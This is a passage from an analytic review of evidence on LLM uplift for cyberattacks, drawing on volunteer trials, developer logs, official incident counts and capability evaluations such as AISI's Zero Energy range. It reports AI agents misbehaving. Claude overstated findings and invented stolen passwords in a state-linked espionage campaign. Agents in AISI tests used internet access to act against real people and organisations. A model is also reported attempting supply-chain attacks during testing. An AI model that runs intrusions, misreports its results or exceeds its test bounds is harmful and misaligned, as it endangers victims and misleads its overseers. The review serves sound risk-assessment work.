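In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent had both a higher score and more findings, and the differences were statistically significant. Forty people were enough to detect an effect here, although RAND's 157 had not been, largely because the effect was much bigger. The design also helped, because pairing people of similar experience removed some of the variation between them, and the scores reflected partial progress that a pass-or-fail result would have missed.

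The agent helped some participants more than others. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without an LLM, while the highest score with the agent was 135. Participants without an LLM also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the other group reported, 11 of them serious. One reason may be that participants using the same model tended to follow similar lines of attack.

Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average participant in either group but never got beyond the outer zone. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and LLMs can together get further into a network than either usually can alone. They may be right, but a single run is weak evidence. The agent could have been unlucky, since seven of the 20 people who worked with it also had no finding on an internal machine.

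The session records provide some further evidence that the humans contributed. Participants intervened 1,131 times, almost half of the time to tell the agent what to do next. Those who intervened more often tended to score higher, though this doesn't prove that intervening raised their scores.

RAND's agent needed much less help than Yu and colleagues' agent. RAND's challenges had a definite end point, while Yu and colleagues' participants had to choose which parts of a network were worth attacking and decide when they had proved something. The teams also used different models. Yu and colleagues picked theirs partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing with safety refusals, so their participants should have lost less time to refusals than RAND's did.

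The rise in actions outside the permitted scope is serious for professional testers, who may attack only what the client has agreed to. Four people took 87% of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but 15 of the 20 participants with the agent went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Criminals have no permitted scope, so this result has little bearing on uplift.

People in the field also now seem to use agents more than chatbots. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used LLM tools for it in the past year. Of these users, more than half relied mainly on general coding agents and 9% on a conversational chatbot. The team recruited respondents through security communities and personal contacts, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Still, an experiment with chatbots now tests a tool that few of these practitioners mainly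 use.

It is unclear whether agents help beginners or skilled people more. RAND's trial suggested larger gains for novices, but a large contest showed the opposite pattern. Hack The Box, the company whose service had hosted Meta's challenges, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams had sizeable productivity gains, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even a weak team in a hacking contest probably knows more than a novice as RAND defines the term.

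Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied a single beginner, who was also one of the paper's two authors. She was a computer science student who had worked in system operation and engineering for about six years but had no hacking experience. Over almost a year, she learned to attempt CTF challenges with an open-source agent framework called Cybersecurity AI. She then tried five challenges from an Austrian national competition, and the authors compared her performance with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted the competition's challenges.

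Schachner and Wachter concluded that the agent made it easier to get started, mostly because it provided an overview, structure and guidance. The effect they describe resembles RAND's "onboarding" uplift, and their account adds some detail about how it might work. They sensibly ran no significance tests, since one person is too few for such a test. The survey doesn't provide a baseline without AI either, because about two-thirds of the respondents had some experience using AI in their own work.

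### How volunteers differ from criminals

All of these participants were acting legally, on targets set up for them. Some differences from real crime make an LLM look less useful than it would be to an attacker, and others make it look more useful, so researchers can't correct the results by scaling them up or down.

Short time limits are the clearest reason these experiments understate how much LLMs help attackers. Meta's volunteers had one hour with the model and Yu's participants had eight, while a criminal has time to learn which requests work. A criminal also profits from a successful attack, whereas Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan for completing the study.

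In other respects the volunteers' task was easier than a real attacker's. Anyone attempting a CTF challenge knows that the designer included a solution, whereas an intruder in a company's network may spend days on a system that has no usable weakness. Intruders also have to avoid being noticed, and a mistake could lead to arrest. An agent that tries many approaches quickly might do well on an undefended practice machine but set off alarms on a real one.

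Criminals can also choose their victims. RAND and Yu gave every participant the same targets, so anyone who couldn't break in failed. A thief who wants money can move on to another company. An agent that succeeds against one target in fifty may therefore be enough for him, though it would probably look useless in an experiment with a few fixed targets.

Volunteers usually have to carry out every stage of an attack themselves, but criminals can buy some of what they need. Hamin and Scott point out that "ransomware-as-a-service" groups sell malicious software that locks a victim's files for ransom, sometimes along with the infrastructure to run it. An LLM that writes such software could greatly help a volunteer who would otherwise have to write it, but add little for a criminal who already has a supplier.

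## What do records of real attacks show?

To learn what criminals and spies do with LLMs, researchers have to work from the traces of real attacks. Developers can read what people asked their models to do, analysts can follow criminal forums or examine the files an intruder left on a victim's machines, and governments count the incidents that victims report. Unlike trials with volunteers, these records cover real attackers and victims. They can also show whether attackers use a model at all. However, they provide no control group, because nobody assigned the model to some attackers and withheld it from others.

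### What developers find in their logs

When attackers use a model through its developer's service, the developer can see each request and often much of the surrounding attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a survey of the available evidence, rates developers' logs of this activity as the clearest and most detailed source on how attackers use AI. Rodriguez and colleagues could draw on Google's records of 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks.

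Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the company's own logs to study 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account holder had done and matched the techniques to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement).

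Most of these people therefore used the model to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. The balance shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year, as the use of Claude to find accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The bans may partly explain why so few people reached the later stages, since someone banned while still writing malicious software can't go on to use Claude inside a victim's network.

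Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so an attack with no known victim would score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware but is not known to have used it still scores above zero. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender but, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

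The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they grant better detection may have contributed. Claude also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, a person who made the same requests in both halves could have scored higher in the second.

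Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled account holders used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do work inside a compromised network for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves. If so, AI is giving real attackers a kind of capability uplift that RAND's volunteers with chatbots rarely showed.

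But the sample may exaggerate how similar the two groups are. The team selected accounts with enough detail to map, which probably excluded beginners who asked a few questions and gave up. Also, no one knows how many techniques these people would have managed without Claude. Guru and colleagues write about which attackers get the most "uplift", but their score doesn't compare anyone's performance with and without the model.

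Four in five of the account holders misused Claude Code, yet those who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores to those who used the agent. On RAND's challenges, by contrast, an agent completed tasks that people with chatbots almost never could. The two findings are compatible because RAND recorded who completed an attack, while Anthropic scored how worrying the activity was.

A developer's logs cover only its own service. Some attackers run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, where no developer sees what they ask. Others use several providers, so each provider sees only part of their activity. The developer also decides what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in how dangerous and how well guarded its models appear.

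### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

The best-documented case also comes from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

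People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimated from the number and speed of the requests that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

Even if people did only 10% to 20% of the work, we can't conclude that the same staff could run five or ten times as many operations. That would be true only if people would otherwise have done all of the work by hand. Hackers have long used programs to automate searches and other routine steps, and the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, which Claude operated. Claude also created extra work for the operators, who had to check its results because it often overstated its findings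 and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

The group clearly gained labour and speed. Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it could presumably have attacked at least some of these organisations without an LLM. Nobody knows how many of the 30 it would have targeted or breached without one. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now "potentially" mount attacks on this scale. That may well be true, but it is a prediction based on a case with experienced attackers.

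The case also shows a limit of counting techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 in the later analysis, but it used only 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk each used about as many. GTG-1002 differed from them in having built software around Claude that let the model go from one stage to the next by itself, and the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for that.

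### Criminal forums and forensic evidence

Criminals buy and sell tools on underground forums and argue about which ones work. Analysts who follow these discussions can learn what criminals want, what they will pay and which models they have adopted. Google's analysts have found people selling models stripped of their safeguards. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes a study by Dupont and colleagues, which found that criminals were debating which models to use and generally doubted that AI helped much in attacks. The conversations dated from January to July 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now, so those doubts may have faded.

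Forum talk is weak evidence of what attackers can do. Many posters are poorly informed, some may be boasting, and many sellers offer bad products for quick money. Skilled groups rarely discuss their methods where outsiders can read them, so a state agency could greatly increase its output with an LLM without leaving any trace on a forum.

Evidence from a victim's systems after an attack is more solid because it comes from a real intrusion. Sometimes it plainly shows the use of AI, as when investigators find code in malicious software that contacts an LLM while the software runs. In a few cases, investigators have reached the attacker's own servers, which is how the company Gambit Security obtained one attacker's instructions and settings for Claude Code.

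Investigators usually have to infer the use of AI from indirect signs, such as an intruder who works faster than a person could. Ordinary automated programs are fast too, so speed alone doesn't prove that an attacker used AI. Even a confirmed case may reveal little about the attacker's skill. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The instructions were rudimentary, which suggests that a beginner could have written them, but an expert in a hurry might have written the same thing.

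Loui said that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Other analysts told CyberScoop that hackers now often build new software for each attack. Investigators traditionally recognised a group by its tools, so this makes it harder to tell whether ten attacks came from ten groups or from one group that has become ten times as productive, which would imply different kinds of uplift.

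Most incidents never reach an analyst because victims tend not to disclose them. Many organisations also don't investigate deeply enough to find out whether the intruder used AI.

### Official counts, and phishing after ChatGPT

Government statistics cover far more victims than any investigator could visit, and officials collect them whether or not anyone suspects that the attacker used AI. Because officials collect them so broadly, the statistics seldom include which tools the attacker used.

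Lukošiūtė and Swanda used counts of this kind to argue that ChatGPT's release had brought no visible surge in phishing. They cited the FBI's flat figures and those of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation. The group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then fell suddenly and stayed roughly stable. The group attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a free web-address service. The counts showed no surge even though developers were already reporting that some attackers used LLMs to write phishing messages and research their victims.

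Freenom's closure makes the group's series nearly useless for detecting a modest effect. If LLMs had increased attacks that spring by a tenth, the collapse in free addresses would have hidden the increase. The FBI's count includes only frauds that people notice and report. The figures are good evidence against a sudden, enormous wave of phishing in 2023, but they can rule out little else.

A steady rate of incidents can conceal changes in who is attacking, as British figures show. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's number, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. The following spring, the rate was still about four a week, but most incidents now came from hostile states rather than criminals, according to The Record's *UK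 cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Over the same months, the share of higher-risk accounts in Anthropic's sample rose. Attackers may have been using AI more without causing more nationally significant incidents, or the two sources may have covered different people.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Attackers used programs that security professionals had designed for authorised testing and that let a model run an attack with little guidance. They combined these programs with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

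The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Yet it also credited the programs with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failures and cost little to run on a large scale. Most of this is what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. It fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. That forecast deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards, though it gave no figure for the increase.

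The timing of the rise is a little puzzling. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) still found no corresponding rise in the exploitation of weaknesses in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. Perhaps incidents take weeks to come to light. Attacks using AI may also have risen while the total did not, because attackers who had worked by hand switched to agents.

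From April to June, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received fewer than 200 reports a month of unauthorised access to personal data. It received 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September and 1,256 for the entire previous fiscal year. An increase this large is unlikely to be random variation.

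The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Each affected company files its own, so if an intruder breaks into one cloud provider that serves 100 businesses, the commission may receive 100 reports of a single attack. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that such incidents are becoming more common. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, but they may discover it long after it happened, so reports made in October may describe earlier break-ins. The figures are preliminary, exclude financial and telecommunications firms, and don't record whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved it.

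The FBI's warning of 5 December goes further on AI but gives no numbers. It said that since at least October, attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not name the victims or the culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

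Accounts of the FBI's warning differ on how much the attackers still do themselves. Faisal's *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (2026) describes attacks "almost entirely on autopilot", while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) stresses that people still pick the targets and supervise. Both descriptions would fit the campaign Anthropic detected in 2025.

The warning centres on Artex, an open-source testing program released in July. Web crawls between June and late November found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. About nine in ten first appeared after Artex was removed from a code-sharing site in October. The count shows how quickly such a program can spread, but not how many attackers use it, because researchers and authorised testers run Artex too.

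### Why the counts do not give a figure for uplift

The number of reported attacks can change even if the number of actual attacks stays the same. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, the US Department of Justice found that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Suppose intruders break into 1,000 companies in each of two years. In the first year, 150 companies report it. In the second, alarming news about AI leads companies to check their systems more carefully, and reports double to 300. There was a lot of such news in autumn 2026. Japanese law requires companies to report breaches, which limits the problem, but companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

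Even a reliable count of attacks involving AI would mostly measure adoption. If a gang carried out 100 attacks by hand last year and 100 with an agent this year, the count of AI-assisted attacks rises by 100 even though the gang is no more active. The term "AI-assisted" can also cover anything from an agent that ran a whole intrusion to a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct a line of code. Investigators may overlook AI where it was used, or assume it was used because it is so widely discussed. The NCSC says that current agents are "noisy" and so easy to detect. Recent counts may therefore include a large share of the clumsy attacks by agents but miss the quiet ones.

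AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AI helped to find many of them. Each fix a company installs removes an opportunity for attackers, so the number of successful attacks could stay level or fall even as each attacker became more capable. This is another reason why the flat phishing figures could not show that LLMs were useless to criminals, since better filters might have offset better emails.

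The most fundamental problem is that we can't observe how many attacks would have happened in October 2026 without LLMs. Comparing October with the previous spring is a poor substitute because other things changed too. A free attack program appeared, open models became cheaper and better, and states may have become more aggressive for their own reasons. Attributing the whole rise to AI repeats the mistake of taking the calm of 2023 as proof that AI made no difference.

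The later evidence still deserves more weight than the earlier. The phishing argument relied on two fairly crude counts that showed no increase. In 2026 a developer, a security company and government agencies in two countries, working from partly separate evidence, all described attackers delegating substantial work to agents. They could be wrong about the scale, but it is hard to believe that all of them mistook ordinary hacking for hacking with agents. Their accounts agree most on speed, cost and volume. They provide much less evidence on whether people who could not have broken into anything a year earlier are now doing so, and most developers' policies on novices depend on that question.

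Records of attacks may not improve, because the attackers the NCSC describes were using open models and illegal resellers, which keeps much of their activity out of the kind of logs that gave Anthropic its detailed picture. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* suggests building more *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. A network of honeypots could count visits by AI agents without relying on victims to notice or report them, but it could not show what the people behind the agents would have done without them.

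## What do tests of a model's own hacking ability measure?

Trials with volunteers are scarce and records of real attacks have no control group, so much of the evidence on LLMs and hacking comes from tests of the models themselves. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, whether or not anyone would use it that way. The evaluator gives the model a task in a closed environment and checks the result. Evaluators can do this without involving criminals, and can repeat the test on every new model.

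The tests range from written questions to attacks on entire simulated networks. More realistic tests usually take longer to build, so the evidence closest to a real attack comes from very few targets.

### Questions and single challenges

The easiest test to run is a written exam. Evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions, and a program marks the answers and reports the share that are correct. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, called this a common way to assess capabilities quickly. A good score shows that the model knows the subject, which matters to a beginner who uses it as a tutor. But an exam can't show what the model does when its first idea fails, as often happens in hacking.

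In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to act, and it passes if it finds the flag. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a "narrow" suite of these tasks, which test skills such as analysing a compiled program without its source code or attacking a website. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 of AISI's challenges. Each model had five attempts at each challenge and learned whether it had succeeded, but got no hints about partial progress.

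Flags make tests easy to score objectively, but a model that does most of the work without capturing the flag scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. The designer also chooses the target, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can find a victim worth attacking. It also leaves out everything an intruder does after the first success.

### Flaws in real software

CTF challenges usually contain invented vulnerabilities, which may be tidier than the ones programmers create by accident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore built *CyberGym*, a benchmark based on 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. In the usual setting, called Level 1, the model receives the source code and a description of the vulnerability, and passes if it triggers it.

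The description of the flaw gives the model a lot of help that an attacker looking for a new flaw wouldn't have. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst calls on the industry to move to tests in which the model must find an unknown flaw and judge whether an attacker could reach it, and on evaluators to count false alarms. CyberGym-E2E, a later benchmark from the same Berkeley group, has 920 tasks that run from discovering a flaw to repairing it.

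Tests on known and unknown software flaws can give opposite impressions of the same model. In September 2026, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* described tests of nine leading models by the American contractor Booz Allen. All nine scored near the maximum when the evaluators had planted a flaw, but zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* bases its scores on network traffic and system logs rather than the models' own claims, a sensible precaution given how often Claude overstated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign.

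Those zeros come from one difficult flaw, which is too small a sample to show that models can't find new ones. In an assessment by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and developed a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

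The security lab Irregular tested the same model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges whose targets include browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Socket reports that Astra solved 86 of them and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

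### Scenarios and simulated networks

A model may be good at each step of an attack and still fail to complete the attack. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well at single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. The benchmark tests models on end-to-end scenarios, and evaluators measure how far a model gets using an *attack tree*, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires.

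Irregular argues that single-task tests hide these failures and so underestimate operational risk. The tests do hide the failures, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. A model that can do the parts but not the whole looks more dangerous in a test of the parts than it is when working alone. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk if a person supplied the missing coordination, or if a newer model could coordinate the tasks itself. Irregular's later *Introducing SOLVE+* says that models can now chain single tasks into full operations.

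Cyber ranges add a network that the model has to navigate on its own. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The score is the share of steps the model completes. This is more informative than whether it captured a single flag, but a model that stalls after step 20 scores 63% and may have obtained nothing of value to an attacker.

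AISI reports that by May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. In both ranges the attacker started with access to the network, so the scores don't measure the ability to break in. The networks were also undefended, and their designers had built in a route to the goal.

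### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two models had solved the hardest, called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers had not planted a route through it. The models' success was therefore evidence that they could find a route themselves.

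*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The models' objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems of the company simulated in the range. They had no login credentials and received no further guidance.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
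|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Many reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it, and doesn't show how human attackers would have done.

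How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly. They formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it is good evidence against the view that models can only repeat attacks they have read about. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said officials had not expected any model to solve the range until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

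Several features of the range made the task easier than AISI had planned or than a real attack would be. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections because they worked badly in a simulation, and the systems lacked the security fixes issued since September. The network ran automated security software, but nobody was monitoring the network. It was also smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. Its small size could help an attacker by leaving less to search, or hinder one by offering fewer ways in.

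AISI plans to test breaking into a network separately from moving around inside it. The next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold.

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a 78% success rate would still win twelve in a row about 5% of the time. All the runs also attacked the same network, so they show that the model can beat Zero Energy very reliably, but its success rate across many different networks could be much lower. According to Zorz, AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, a limit that matters even more for uplift.

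### Cyber time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, since 20% on hard challenges may be more impressive than 60% on easy ones. A *time horizon* puts models on a common scale. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR developed the method for software tasks, and other researchers have applied it to hacking.

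They begin by finding out how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on all the tasks, record how often it succeeds, and fit a curve that relates success to length. A simple version of the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is four hours and b is 1. At tasks of one hour, t/h is a quarter, and P comes to 0.8. The model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, so a horizon means little until the reader knows which success rate it refers to.

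The horizon also depends on how many *tokens* (short pieces of text) the model may read and write. AISI's example of a full statement of a horizon is that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

Researchers then plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

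The main independent estimate comes from Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia. Its study used 291 tasks and drew on work with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates rest on different conditions:

| | AISI, February 2026 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
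| Required success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Tokens per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Earlier or longer-run estimate | 8 months, made in November 2025 | 9.8 months since 2019 |

Lyptus estimated a horizon of about three hours for the best models it tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. This isn't directly comparable to AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, because the methods differ. The doubling times are easier to compare, since a consistent difference in method affects early and late models alike. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The agreement between these doubling times makes it unlikely that the growth is an artifact of one set of tasks.

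However, the data on how long the tasks take human experts are weak. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and AISI has few timings for those six. Leaving out any single model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one release, but this check doesn't test how a different set of long tasks would affect it.

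A poor choice of human times can shift the whole scale. In June 2025, Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons doubled about every five months, as he recalls in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025). Many of his task lengths were the times of the first team to solve a challenge in a hacking contest. The fastest team needs much less time than an ordinary expert, so both the tasks and the horizons looked shorter than they were. In a discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that this might partly explain why his horizons were so far below METR's. The rise from six minutes to three hours in under a year therefore reflects both progress in models and changes in method.

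A horizon is also an average over very uneven abilities. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and succeed at others that people find hard. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The trend therefore doesn't show whether a model has the particular skill an attacker needs.

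### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model rarely shows everything it can do on its first attempt with basic tools. *Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability by giving it suitable prompts and tools and enough time and computing budget. If the evaluator makes too little effort, they may underestimate the model because the set-up was poor.

Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits*, an early example, tested several models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With ordinary tools, no model completed an attack, and the best result was Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracting a single file from one network. With a specialised toolkit, models of the same kind could complete attacks. The researchers had made parts of the toolkit for these particular networks, so the gain might have been smaller elsewhere. Still, anyone who had tested the models only with ordinary tools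 would have concluded that they posed no threat to such networks.

The computing budget matters at least as much today. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget on several benchmarks. They also let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long for the context window, and submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately chose simple methods that anyone could copy, yet performance rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity.

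On AISI's narrow tasks, models solved about 8% of the challenges only with budgets of ten million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI found that the compute a model needs rises with the time a task would take a person, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which determine the time horizon. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon from about two hours to about 14. Lyptus found a similar effect for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens.

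AISI's figure of 14 hours is somewhat uncertain because it relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks tested, the longest of which was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in May. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Tests with small token budgets also understate progress between models, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the year before the analysis, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The well-known doubling time of 4.7 months comes from the smaller budget, which AISI kept so that old and new results would be comparable. It probably underestimates how quickly models' maximum capabilities are growing.

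How much of this hidden ability an attacker can use depends on their money and patience. McFadyen and colleagues note that results with large budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, and results with small budgets what poorer misusers could do. This distinction matters somewhat less as costs fall. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, well below the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an amateur operation. That figure covers only computing, though, and an amateur would also need a model that did not refuse.

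AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards when it tested them on Zero Energy. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but the results are therefore not a lower bound on what a user of the public product could get. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it lacked the ability, because it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

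Safety precautions can also lower scores. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. In a few runs, agents used the access to act against real people and organisations, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened the controls on internet access before resuming. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which was the responsible decision but left the model without a source of information that any criminal could use.

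### Why a score can be too high

A model's score may overstate its chances against a company, even if it understates what the model can do on a practice target. The most important reason for the overstatement is the absence of defenders. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. RAND's re-test with agents, by Sperisen and colleagues, had no defenders either. In such tests, noisy attempts that might get an intruder caught at a company only slow the model down.

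One result suggests that stealth does not improve automatically with other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra solved more than twice as many FrontierCyber challenges. If evasion is the bottleneck in attacks on defended networks, the large rise in the other scores may have added less to the danger than it seems. Evasion matters little, however, in attacks on the many organisations whose networks nobody monitors.

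Zero Energy only partly closes this gap because it had automated security software but no defenders to respond. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or caused damage on a live network.

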